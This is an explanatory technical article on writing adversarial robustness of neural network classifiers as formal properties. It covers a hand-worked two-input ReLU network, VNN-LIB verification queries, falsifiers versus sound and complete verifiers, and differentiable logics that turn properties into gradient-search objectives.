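# Writing adversarial robustness as a formal property and testing neural networks against it with gradient search

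## What it means to test a network against a property

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the same answer when its input is changed in small, deliberately chosen ways. Machine learning researchers look for changes that alter a neural network's answer, usually by following gradients. Researchers in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves statements about programs, write what the network must do as a logical formula and try to establish whether it is true. Both groups are asking whether any permitted input produces a forbidden output. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) states the attacker's search as a verification problem in which the network is the system under study, the attacker is its environment and robustness is the specification.

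### A network as a function

To test a neural network against a property, we treat the network as a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list. A classifier returns one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The network computes its output in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function, called the activation, to each result. A common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined by ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

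Take a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two ReLU units, h1 and h2, and two class scores, y0 and y1:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)  and  h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y0 = 1  and  y1 = h1 + h2

At the input (0, 0), both units output 0, so the scores are y0 = 1 and y1 = 0 and the network predicts class 0. This point is the reference input, and the property concerns the inputs around it.

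The gradient of an output with respect to the input is a list of slopes, one for each input number. Each slope measures how fast the output rises as that number rises while the others stay fixed. At the point (0.3, 0.1), h1 = 0.4 and h2 = 0.2, so y1 = 0.6. Both units are positive there, so y1 simplifies to (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1. The gradient is therefore (2, 0), so adding 0.01 to x1 adds 0.02 to y1, while a small change to x2 doesn't change y1. Training a network also uses gradients, but with respect to the weights. During testing, the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

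ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, so its gradient is undefined there (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*). In the small network, both units receive exactly zero at the reference input.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an ordinary input with a small change chosen to make the network get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and optimised over the pixels to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong class. For every network and image they studied, they found a change that a person could hardly see.

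Szegedy and colleagues compared optimised changes with random noise on a network that read handwritten digits and had two hidden layers of 100 units each. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, optimised changes with an average size of 0.058 made it misclassify every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of the images. A tester who had tried only random noise would have thought the network very stable. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" of the input space that random sampling around an image rarely hits. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that their main cause is the largely linear behaviour of neural networks, and used that idea to derive a simple, fast way to generate them.

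Who first found adversarial examples depends on which attacks count. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), like much of the literature, credits the 2013 work on images with the first empirical observation. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call this a misconception and trace the field to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few well-chosen words in a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving it readable. Gradient search against neural networks also began partly outside image recognition. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, used gradient descent to lower a malware detector's score while keeping the altered file within a fixed distance of the original. The 2013 work on images was therefore surprising for a narrower reason,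 which was that networks with excellent accuracy on photographs failed under changes too small to notice.

### A property and its negation

Nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, so nobody can prove that a network does it correctly. Albarghouthi draws the practical conclusion that one should verify narrower statements, which people can write down exactly. Such a statement is a property, or specification, and it has this form:

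for every input x, if x meets the precondition, then the network's output on x meets the postcondition.

The precondition says which inputs the property covers, and the postcondition says what must be true of the outputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write this with sets, requiring f(x) to lie in a set 𝒴 whenever x lies in a set 𝒳. Some properties don't involve small changes to an input. Albarghouthi gives an example from the verification literature, for a network that steers an aircraft away from intruders. When a slow intruder is more than 55,947 feet from a fast aircraft, the score for "do nothing" must stay below a threshold (the network selects the action with the lowest score).

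Local robustness is the most studied case. Its precondition admits every input within a distance ε of one reference input, and its postcondition requires the score of the reference input's class to exceed every other score. The admitted inputs form the perturbation set, which is a box if distance means the largest change to any single input number. The property is called local because it covers only the inputs in this set.

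The negation of a property is the statement that some input x meets the precondition but the network's output on x breaks the postcondition. Such an x is called a counterexample, or violation, and the property is true exactly when none exists. Verification tools work on the negation, and VNN-LIB, the field's standard language for writing these problems, follows the same approach. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as satisfiable (SAT) if some input makes all its conditions true together, and unsatisfiable (UNSAT) otherwise. The verdicts are easy to misread because the conditions describe a counterexample, so SAT means that the property is false and UNSAT means that it holds.

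A single violating input is enough to prove SAT, and anybody can check it by running the network on it and looking at the scores. Testing more inputs can't prove UNSAT when the precondition admits infinitely many, as it usually does, because the next one might fail. The rules of the annual competition for verification tools reflect this difference. When two tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the tool that reports a violation, and the organisers accept its answer only if it supplies a valid counterexample, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. This rule is sensible because a tool that has found a violation can always show the input that causes it.

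### The exact answer for the small network

For the two-input network, the local robustness property around (0, 0) reads: for every x1 and x2 between −ε and ε, y0 > y1. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Here it is

y0 − y1 = 1 − h1 − h2

and a margin of zero or below is a violation. The network is robust if the smallest margin anywhere in the box is positive, so the task is to find the largest value that h1 + h2 can take there. Each unit is either positive or zero, which gives four cases, and within each case y1 is a plain linear expression.

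| Positive units | Where this happens | y1 | Gradient of y1 | Largest y1 in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| h1 only | x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | (1, 1) | 2ε, at (ε, ε) |
| h2 only | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | x1 − x2 | (1, −1) | 2ε, at (ε, −ε) |
| both | x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | 2·x1 | (2, 0) | 2ε, where x1 = ε |

y1 is largest along the whole right-hand edge of the box, where it equals 2ε. The smallest margin is therefore 1 − 2ε, which is positive exactly when ε is below 0.5.

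At ε = 0.4, the smallest margin is 0.2 and the property holds at every point in the box. At ε = 0.6, it fails at (0.6, 0), where both units give 0.6, y1 is 1.2, and the network outputs class 1. At ε = 0.5, both scores equal 1 at (0.5, 0), and this tie violates the strict inequality in the postcondition. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) instead assigns a tied input to the class with the smallest index. Under that convention, the network would still count as robust at ε = 0.5, the only value of ε for which the choice changes the result.

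Liu and colleagues define the maximum allowable disturbance as the distance from the reference input to the nearest input that breaks the postcondition. For this network it is 0.5. This distance is rarely known for real networks, so an example where it is known is useful for checking any method.

### Falsifiers and verifiers

A falsifier looks only for counterexamples to a property, so its only valid results are a counterexample or "unknown". DNNF, a falsifier from the University of Virginia, runs adversarial attacks against a property. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), it "will not prove that a property holds".

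The small network shows why. Suppose ε is 0.51, which makes the property false, and a tester draws points at random from the box. The violating inputs fill a thin strip at the right-hand edge, about 1% of the area. A hundred random points will all miss the strip about 37% of the time, and the tester will then see only passes even though the property is false. Gradient search is much better than random sampling at finding such a strip, but its failure to find a violation doesn't prove the property either, because it may have stopped too early or started in the wrong place. Biggio and colleagues warned in their first description of the method that descent can end in a local minimum without crossing the decision boundary.

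A verifier is a method that can prove that no counterexample exists. The four-case table is a proof of this kind. Practical verifiers compute guaranteed bounds on the outputs over the whole perturbation set or solve systems of constraints. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a correct decision instead of returning "unknown". At ε = 0.4, a sound but incomplete verifier might return "unknown" even though the network is robust. At ε = 0.51, it could not return "holds", because the network is not robust there.

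Definitions of soundness and completeness vary a little. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, describe them in terms of errors. A sound method misses no violations but may raise false alarms, and a complete method raises no false alarms but may miss violations. By this description, a search that reports "safe" whenever it finds no violation is complete, but it is not complete if completeness means always deciding correctly. Under the definition that Liu and colleagues use, a falsifier that only answers "violated" or "unknown" is trivially sound because it never claims a proof, so soundness is useful only in a method that sometimes claims one.

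Two entrants in the 2026 competition respond differently when they find no violation. SobolBox samples the box, improves the most promising points by optimisation, and records the range of outputs it finds. If that range contains no violation, it reports UNSAT. But the recorded range can be narrower than the true one. On the small network at ε = 0.51, SobolBox might find no y1 above 0.99 and so report a false property as proved. Its developer describes these UNSAT results as "high-confidence but unsound". SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, first searches with projected gradient descent (repeated gradient steps that stay inside the perturbation set) and then attempts a proof. If neither succeeds, it returns "unknown". The scoring favours this caution. Ladner and colleagues report that a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none and a wrong answer loses 150.

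A verifier that is both sound and complete can take too long to run. The small network has two ReLU units and so four cases, and each further unit can double the number, so a network with 100 units may have more than 10³⁰. Cleverer methods avoid most of the cases most of the time, but Wurm classifies the general problem, checking that inputs within given limits always produce outputs within given limits, as co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. For problems of this kind, a violation always has a short certificate. Here it lists which units are positive and which postcondition fails, leaving a linear program that a computer can solve quickly. Properties that hold cannot all have comparably short certificates unless the complexity classes NP and co-NP are equal. Meng and colleagues observe that tool builders therefore usually give up one of soundness, completeness or finishing in a reasonable time,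 and that recent verifiers commonly give up completeness.

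## Writing robustness as a logical formula

The small network's local robustness property, that y0 > y1 for every x1 and x2 between −ε and ε, depends on five choices: the reference input and its label, the distance measure, the size of ε, the limits of the valid input domain, and the condition on the outputs. Changing one of these choices can make a true property false, even if the network stays the same.

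### The reference input and its label

Ideally, a property would cover exactly the inputs the network will receive in use, but nobody can write a formula for the set of all traffic sign photographs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, explain that people usually approximate such a set with small regions around the inputs in a dataset. A robustness figure for a whole test set therefore counts how many local properties hold, with one property per image.

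Each property must also specify the label that nearby inputs should receive. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) uses the true label of the reference input. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) uses the class the network assigns to the reference input. These requirements differ only when the network misclassifies the reference input. If the true label of (0, 0) were class 1, the small network would fail the true-label version even at ε = 0, because the reference input would itself be a counterexample. The network would still pass the own-output version for every ε below 0.5.

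Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, prefer the network's own output to the true label, at least in training, because the true label mixes accuracy into a measure of robustness. That is a good reason when testing whether the answer is stable. But a tester who wants to know how often the answer stays correct under attack needs the true label, since a network that calls every image a cat is perfectly stable even when it is wrong.

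### Distance and ε

The most common way to measure distance is by the largest change to any single input, so the points within ε form a box. Euclidean distance gives a ball, and other measures add up the changes or count the changed inputs. For the small network, the largest change, the Euclidean distance and the sum of the changes all give a threshold of 0.5, because the nearest violation, (0.5, 0), changes only one input. The box and the ball still contain different points. At ε = 0.6, the violation (0.55, 0.55) is inside the box but outside the ball, because its Euclidean distance is 0.78.

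The difference grows with the number of inputs. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 numbers, so the corners of its box lie √3072·ε, or about 55 times ε, from the centre in Euclidean distance. A value of ε therefore means little unless the distance measure is also given. The number of inputs allowed to change matters too. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark on VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, whose properties range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values.

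Typical values of ε are small. One competition benchmark uses 1/255 on small photographs, which is one brightness step in an ordinary image file, and another goes up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. These numbers rarely come from a safety requirement. The 1/255 benchmark leaves out images on which a strong gradient attack found a violation and images that a simple bounding method could already prove robust. In a power-grid benchmark, the perturbation size was set by testing whether a gradient attack succeeded easily. This is a sensible way to make hard problems for verifiers, but it doesn't show how much disturbance a deployed system will face.

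A reasonable ε also has an upper limit. If two reference images with different labels lie within 2ε of each other, their boxes overlap, and no network can give an image in the overlap both labels. Casadio and colleagues warn that classification properties can become logically inconsistent in this way when a dataset contains inputs close to a decision boundary, the surface where the network's predicted class changes.

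### The limits of the valid domain

A box around an image with black pixels contains points that aren't valid images, because a black pixel can't get any darker. The precondition can exclude these points. Dreossi and colleagues do this with a separate admissibility constraint in their definition, such as x ∈ [0, 1]^m for an image with m pixel values between 0 and 1. Cordeiro and colleagues show the same restriction in Vehicle, a specification language for neural networks, where the precondition requires the perturbation to be small and the perturbed image to be valid.

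Leaving the restriction out can produce false alarms. Suppose the small network's inputs come from sensors that can only report values between −0.4 and 0.4. Then y1 can never exceed 0.8 and the network is robust for every ε. But a property that ignores the sensors' range fails at ε = 0.6 because of the input (0.6, 0), which the sensors can't produce.

Some inputs can take only certain values. Narodytska and colleagues treat images as lists of whole numbers, whereas most verifiers treat each pixel as a real number and so allow brightness levels that no ordinary image file can store. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the same problem for a yes-or-no input that the network receives as 1.0 or 0.0. Writing "x = 0 or x = 1" is exact, but each such alternative makes verification require much more computation, so people usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, which also allows meaningless values such as 0.97. A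 property proved for this larger set also holds for the smaller one, but a counterexample may be invalid because it uses one of the meaningless values.

One competition benchmark builds the exact restriction to inputs of 0 or 1 into its networks. Each network has a second output that becomes positive whenever an input is neither 0 nor 1, and a counterexample satisfies the query only if this output is zero or negative.

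### Four conditions on the output

Casadio and colleagues compare four definitions of robustness that researchers use, often without saying which one they mean. All four begin "for every x with |x − x̂| ≤ ε", where x̂ is the reference input, and differ in what they require of the output N(x). In the definitions, y is the label, and ‖·‖ measures the distance between two lists of scores.

- Classification robustness: argmax N(x) = y, where argmax picks the class with the highest score.
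- Standard robustness: ‖N(x) − N(x̂)‖ ≤ δ. The scores may move by at most δ.
- Lipschitz robustness: ‖N(x) − N(x̂)‖ ≤ L·|x − x̂|. The scores may move by at most L times as far as the input did.
- Strong classification robustness: N(x)_y > η. The probability that the network gives to class y must stay above η.

We can evaluate all four definitions for the small network, using the largest change in any coordinate as the distance for both inputs and outputs. Only y1 changes, and it starts at 0, so the output moves by y1, which is at most 2ε in the box. For the fourth definition, we must first convert the scores to probabilities, usually with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The probability of class 0 is then 1/(1 + e^(y1−1)).

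| Definition | Holds for the small network when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | ε < 0.5 | holds at ε = 0.48 |
| Standard | 2ε ≤ δ | with δ = 0.8, holds up to ε = 0.4 |
| Lipschitz | L ≥ 2, whatever ε is | with L = 1.9, fails at every ε above 0 |
| Strong classification | 1/(1 + e^(2ε−1)) > η | with η = 0.52, holds below about ε = 0.46 |

Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies standard robustness with δ = εL, because |x − x̂| is at most ε inside the perturbation set, so L·|x − x̂| is at most εL. The converse fails because standard robustness allows the whole change to happen close to the reference input. Take a network with one input whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 0.001, and then stays at 1. Around the input 0, it meets standard robustness with ε = 0.5 and δ = 1, but it meets Lipschitz robustness only if L is at least 1,000. A ReLU network always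 has some valid L, because it is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces, though that L may be too large to be useful. Casadio and colleagues say that some models with standard robustness have no valid L at all, which is true of functions with jumps or infinitely steep slopes.

Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness when η is at least 0.5, because the inequality is strict and a class with more than half of the probability must have the highest score. Below 0.5 the implication fails. At ε = 0.6, the lowest probability of class 0 in the small network is 0.45, so the network satisfies the strong property with η = 0.4 even though it changes its answer. Classification robustness does not imply the strong version either. At ε = 0.48, the network always answers class 0, but the probability of that class falls to 0.51, below the threshold of 0.52 that Casadio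 and colleagues take from earlier work.

This ordering depends on the outputs being probabilities. Casadio and colleagues used the verifier Marabou, which could not handle softmax, so they replaced the softmax layer with one that only limits each score to between −100 and 100. A raw score can be above 0.52 without being the highest. In the small network, the raw score y0 is always 1, so a strong classification property applied to raw scores would hold for every ε, including those at which the network predicts class 1.

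Neither standard robustness nor classification robustness implies the other. At ε = 0.4, the small network keeps its class, but its output moves by 0.8, so it fails standard robustness with δ = 0.5. At ε = 0.6 and δ = 1.2, it passes standard robustness, but its class changes. Casadio and colleagues give the example of an image that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% confidence. If a tiny change to the image raises the confidence to 91%, the output moves a long way but the class stays the same. A change that lowers the confidence to 49% barely moves the output, but the class becomes 9.

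Standard robustness can guarantee the class if we also know the margin at the reference input. When no score moves by more than δ, the margin shrinks by at most 2δ, so the class can't change if the margin is above 2δ. The small network has a margin of 1 at (0, 0), which guarantees its class for δ below 0.5 and so for ε below 0.25. The true limit on ε is 0.5, and the guarantee is more cautious because it allows for a fall in y0 that never happens.

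Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding both classification definitions where possible, mainly because of inputs near decision boundaries. This makes some sense for a training objective, but for a test it depends on which output the rest of the system uses. If a car decides whether to brake from the predicted class alone, a change of class is the failure that matters, and classification robustness describes it without an extra number to choose. Lipschitz robustness is the hardest to interpret, as they point out, because someone has to decide how much a probability may change for a given change in pixels.

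### Does argmax rule out gradients?

DL2 turns logical formulas into functions for gradient methods to minimise. Casadio and colleagues also say that it cannot turn classification robustness into a loss function, "as argmax is not differentiable". They are right about argmax itself, which returns the number of a class. In the small network with x2 = 0, it is 0 until x1 reaches 0.5 and 1 beyond that. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so a gradient search gets no direction from it.

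But the formula doesn't need argmax. "Class y has the highest score" means the same as "the score of y exceeds the score of every other class j", which is a conjunction of ordinary inequalities:

N(x)_y > N(x)_j for every j ≠ y.

Each inequality compares two scores that have gradients almost everywhere. The small network has only one inequality, y0 > y1, and near (0.3, 0.1) the margin y0 − y1 has a slope of −2 in x1. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) likewise defines a class's region as the inputs where the margin for that class is positive. Narodytska and colleagues encode argmax exactly through pairwise comparisons of scores, and the Vehicle code in Cordeiro and colleagues' paper also uses score inequalities.

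Casadio and colleagues also object that comparing with the network's own answer requires argmax at the reference input. But the reference input stays fixed during a test, so we can compute its class once and treat it as a constant, and no gradient has to pass through argmax. Gradient search can therefore test classification robustness as readily as the other three definitions, and the argmax objection is no reason to replace classification robustness with the strong version.

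### Local and global robustness

The obvious global version of local robustness drops the reference input and applies to every pair of inputs:

for all x and x′, if |x − x′| ≤ ε, then argmax N(x) = argmax N(x′).

Almost no useful classifier satisfies this for any ε above zero. On any line from an input of one class to an input of another, the predicted class changes somewhere, and we can pick two points on either side of the change that are as close together as we like. The small network, for example, puts (0.49, 0) in class 0 and (0.51, 0) in class 1. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes that only trivial classifiers are globally robust in this sense. It also points out that proving local robustness at selected inputs can't guarantee global robustness, because there are always other inputs where local robustness fails.

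The argument requires the whole line to lie inside the input domain. A domain containing only real photographs might have wide gaps between the classes, so a network could be robust everywhere in it, but nobody can write down a definition of that domain.

Researchers have changed the definition in several ways, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreement on what global robustness means. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an output, ⊥, for inputs where the network cannot certify its answer. Two nearby inputs must then have the same class unless at least one of them receives ⊥. For the small network with ε = 0.1, returning ⊥ whenever y1 is from 0.9 to 1.1 suffices. Inputs of class 0 then have y1 below 0.9 and inputs of class 1 have y1 above 1.1, so a move of 0.1, which changes y1 by at most 0.2, cannot take an input from one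 class to the other. The drawback is that inputs in a strip along the boundary get no answer.

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) still states the property in terms of classes, but covers only inputs that the network classifies with at least a given confidence. It looks for the smallest confidence at which the property holds. If confidence means the margin, the small network at ε = 0.1 is safe wherever its margin exceeds 0.2. A targeted variant forbids only changes from the original class to one named class, which suits designers who can tolerate some mistakes but not others.

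Narodytska and colleagues define universal robustness, a property between local and global robustness. A network has this property on a fixed set of images if no single perturbation can make it misclassify a given share of them. This is closer than local robustness to the situation of an attacker who has to print one sticker for many scenes, because local robustness allows a different perturbation for every image.

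### Writing the query in VNN-LIB

A solver needs the negated property in a file. For the small network at ε = 0.4, a query in VNN-LIB 2.0 looks like this:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(assert (>= X[0] -0.4))
(assert (<= X[0]  0.4))
(assert (>= X[1] -0.4))
(assert (<= X[1]  0.4))

(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
```

Each operator comes before the values it compares. Indices start at 0, so X[0] is x1 and Y[0] is y0. The first four assertions are the precondition. The last is the negated postcondition, which uses ≤ because a tie counts as a violation. The network's weights are in a separate file, usually in ONNX format, and whoever runs the solver matches that file to the name f. The correct verdict is UNSAT. With 0.6 in place of 0.4, the correct verdict is SAT, and a solver could return the input (0.6, 0) as evidence.

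The writer has to negate the property by hand, and it is easy to make a mistake. If the last line were (> Y[0] Y[1]), the solver would search for an input that the network classifies correctly, and it would return SAT even for a perfectly robust network. With ten classes, the negation is a disjunction, because an input is a counterexample if any one of the other nine classes scores at least as high as the correct class. If the writer joins the nine comparisons with "and" instead of "or", the solver searches for an input at which all nine classes do so at once, and an UNSAT result is very weak evidence of robustness.

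*The CAISAR Platform* (2025) traces the limits of the first version of VNN-LIB to its original purpose, expressing local robustness. That version had no formal grammar, so solvers accepted slightly different files, and it assumed one network with one input and one output. People worked around this by changing the network. For example, Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that compares a network's output with a linear function of its input. A VNN-LIB file could not relate the two, so the benchmark's proposers added a connection that copies the input to the output.

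Version 2.0 has a formal grammar, a type system and a mathematical definition of what each query means, which Roy and colleagues checked for consistency in the proof assistant Agda. A query can include several networks, networks with several inputs and outputs, and conditions on values inside a network. The type "real" in the query above lets the solver treat the network as a function on real numbers, although computers run it with rounded arithmetic. To rule this out, the query's writer declares a type such as float32 instead.

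Global robustness shows the difference between the versions, since it involves two runs of the same network. In version 2.0, the negated global property for the small network with ε = 0.1 begins with two declarations:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [2]))
```

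Assertions then require X and U to differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate, Y[0] to exceed Y[1], and V[0] to be at most V[1]. The answer is SAT, for example with X = (0.49, 0) and U = (0.51, 0). Version 1.0 required users to merge the two copies into one network file first. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) lists two drawbacks of merging: the solver no longer checks the file that people deploy, and it can't reuse results from one copy on the other. The "equal-to" line makes this reuse possible. A similar line, "isomorphic-to", links networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

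In the 2026 competition, all 24 benchmarks of the main track came in both versions, and four of the six in the extended track came only in version 2.0. The new version doesn't make files shorter, because every pixel still needs its own lower and upper bound. A query for VGGNet16 needs about 300,000 bounds. Languages such as Vehicle and CAISAR's let people write the property in a few lines and have the long file generated automatically.

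### Does the perturbation set match what was wanted?

A solver checks the property as written, even if its author meant something else. Pixel boxes are popular because they are easy to write and every verifier accepts them, but they match few of the changes that a camera produces. Shifting an image of a black-and-white edge sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white, a change of 1.0, when ε is usually below 0.04. The shifted image looks the same to a person but lies far outside the box. Yet the box contains fine noise patterns that no camera would record. Pixel boxes are reasonable for modeling an attacker who edits image files, but less so for modeling weather or a shaky camera.

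MetaRoom, another competition benchmark, defines perturbations as camera movements. Its proposers built detailed three-dimensional models of indoor scenes, moved a virtual camera forwards or turned it slightly, and recorded how each pixel changed. The perturbation is therefore measured in metres or degrees, though it is tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The competition version takes the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement and uses the box of all images within those bounds. A camera moving along one line produces only a curve of images, so this 5,376-dimensional box contains many images that no camera position would give.

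In the small network, the box around a camera movement can contain a counterexample that the movement never reaches. Suppose the movement takes the input along the straight line from (0.4, 0) to (0, 0.8). At both ends y1 is 0.8, and it is lower in between, so the network answers class 0 throughout. The smallest box around this line has a corner at (0.4, 0.8), where y1 is 1.2 and the answer is class 1. A proof on the box would have covered the whole movement, but this counterexample does not show that the answer changes during the movement.

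Ladner and colleagues describe another approach, in which a generative network learns a kind of distortion, such as slanting a handwritten digit. The tester connects this generator to the classifier and perturbs the generator's settings instead of the pixels. The perturbation set then contains only images that the generator can produce, so the property leaves out any real distortion that the generator never learned.

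Text needs a different construction because a small number such as 0.01 can't be added to a word. In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model first converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of 30 numbers, which a small network then classifies. The sentences include questions about whether a chatbot is human and requests for medical advice. For each sentence in the class of interest, the benchmark's proposers generated variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words and by asking a language model for paraphrases. They embedded the variants and used the smallest box containing them all as the perturbation set. This set therefore follows meaning more closely than a box of equal width in every direction would.

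A paraphrase that nobody generated may still fall outside the box, and a sentence with a different meaning may fall inside it. Many points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample can be a list of 30 numbers that no typed sentence would produce. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the embedding model.

Xie and colleagues use a second network to express the part of a property that people can't write down. To require that a car slows down at stop signs, they train a separate network g to recognise stop signs and write the property as "if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate". They call g a specification network. A specification network can also keep the search close to real data. An autoencoder, which is a network trained to reproduce its input, usually does this badly for inputs unlike its training data, so requiring it to reproduce x well excludes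 most noise. In their tests on handwritten digits, the counterexamples found without this requirement looked like random noise, while the two they show that were found with it looked like digits.

The specification network g can also be wrong, so a counterexample may come from an error in g instead of f. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training g on different data, preferably with a different architecture. In their tests on traffic signs, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, the verifier proved that every network gives the right class whenever g detects that class. They believe this happened because g never detected the class, which makes the property true of any network. A tester can check for this by first using the solver to search for an input on which g outputs "yes", since the proof shows nothing about f if that query is UNSAT.

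Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, attach small linear classifiers to the hidden layers of the network under test instead of training a separate network. Each classifier is trained to detect a concept such as "red" or "octagonal", and the concepts are used to write properties such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". An input violates this property if the network detects both concepts but doesn't classify the input as a stop sign. Ordinary attacks are the special case with no concepts in the precondition. The method can also find inconsistencies that ordinary attacks would miss, such as an image that the network still classifies as a stop sign although it no longer detects an octagon. Because the concept detectors are linear, VNN-LIB 2.0 can express these conditions as inequalities on values inside the network.

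Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that the set of outputs that count as violations is never larger than for an ordinary attack. They hypothesize that this makes searches more efficient and the resulting examples more useful for training. A smaller set of violations also makes the property weaker. If an attacker changes a few pixels so that the network detects neither "red" nor "stop sign", the implication still holds because its precondition is false, even though the car drives through the junction. A tester who uses concept-based properties should therefore check ordinary classification robustness as well.

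## Turning the formula into a function that gradients can follow

A formula's truth value, like argmax, is constant except where it jumps, so it gives a gradient search no direction. For a single comparison such as y0 ≤ y1, the difference y0 − y1 is more useful because it shrinks as y1 approaches y0 from below and reaches zero exactly where violations begin.

Most formulas combine comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". A differentiable logic assigns a number to each comparison and an arithmetic operation to each connective, so a program can build the function for the whole formula from the functions for its parts.

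### Three sets of rules

Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019) designed DL2, one of the first differentiable logics for neural networks, and used it both to train networks and to search for inputs that satisfy a formula. DL2 gives each formula a loss that is zero when the formula is true and positive when it is false.

The minimum and maximum rules also use negative numbers, so their value shows by what margin a true formula holds. They belong to signal temporal logic, a language for stating requirements on signals that change over time. Positive numbers usually mean "true" in that logic, but the table below reverses the sign so that lower is truer, as in DL2.

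Fuzzy logics use degrees of truth from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The table shows one of them, product logic, with the comparison rule that *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) uses for positive numbers. In the three columns of rules, A and B stand for the values of the formulas A and B.

| Formula | DL2 | Minimum and maximum | Product logic |
|---|---|---|---|
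| a ≤ b | max(a − b, 0) | a − b | 1 − max((a − b)/(a + b), 0) |
| A and B | A + B | max(A, B) | A·B |
| A or B | A·B | min(A, B) | A + B − A·B |
| not A | rewrite the formula | −A | 1 − A |
| Value when true | 0 | 0 or below | 1 |

DL2 represents "true" as a loss of zero. It therefore translates "and" as a sum, because a sum of non-negative losses is zero only if all of them are zero, and "or" as a product, which is zero if any of its factors is. DL2 treats a = b as "a ≤ b and b ≤ a", which gives the loss |a − b|.

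Negation is harder for DL2 because every true formula has loss zero, whether barely true or true by a wide margin, so the loss can't be used to work out how far a true formula is from being false. DL2 therefore moves each "not" inwards before computing any loss. "Not (A and B)" becomes "(not A) or (not B)", and "not (a ≤ b)" becomes "b < a".

### A worked example with three scores

Suppose a classifier gives an input the scores y0 = 2.0, y1 = 1.5 and y2 = 0.3, and the correct class is 0. A violation is an input where y0 ≤ y1 or y0 ≤ y2. Here y0 exceeds y1 by 0.5 and y2 by 1.7.

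The minimum rule gives min(0.5, 1.7) = 0.5, which is the margin. Raising y1 lowers this loss at a rate of 1, while a small change to y2 has no effect, so only the closer rival class receives gradient. DL2 multiplies the two values, giving 0.5 × 1.7 = 0.85. Raising y1 lowers the product at a rate of 1.7 and raising y2 lowers it at a rate of 0.5, so both rivals receive gradient and the closer one receives more.

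In product logic, "y0 ≤ y1" is true to degree 1 − 0.5/3.5 = 0.857 and "y0 ≤ y2" to degree 1 − 1.7/2.3 = 0.261. The "or" rule combines them into 0.894, which a search would try to raise to 1. Adding 10 to every score changes neither the class nor the gaps between scores, but it raises the truth of "y0 ≤ y1" from 0.857 to 0.979.

Łukasiewicz logic, another fuzzy logic, does worse on this example. Its "or" adds the two degrees and caps the result at 1. Here the sum is 1.118, so the formula counts as fully true. The search would therefore report a violation at an input that the network classifies correctly. The function is also flat where the cap applies, so the gradient is zero and can't move the search away from that input.

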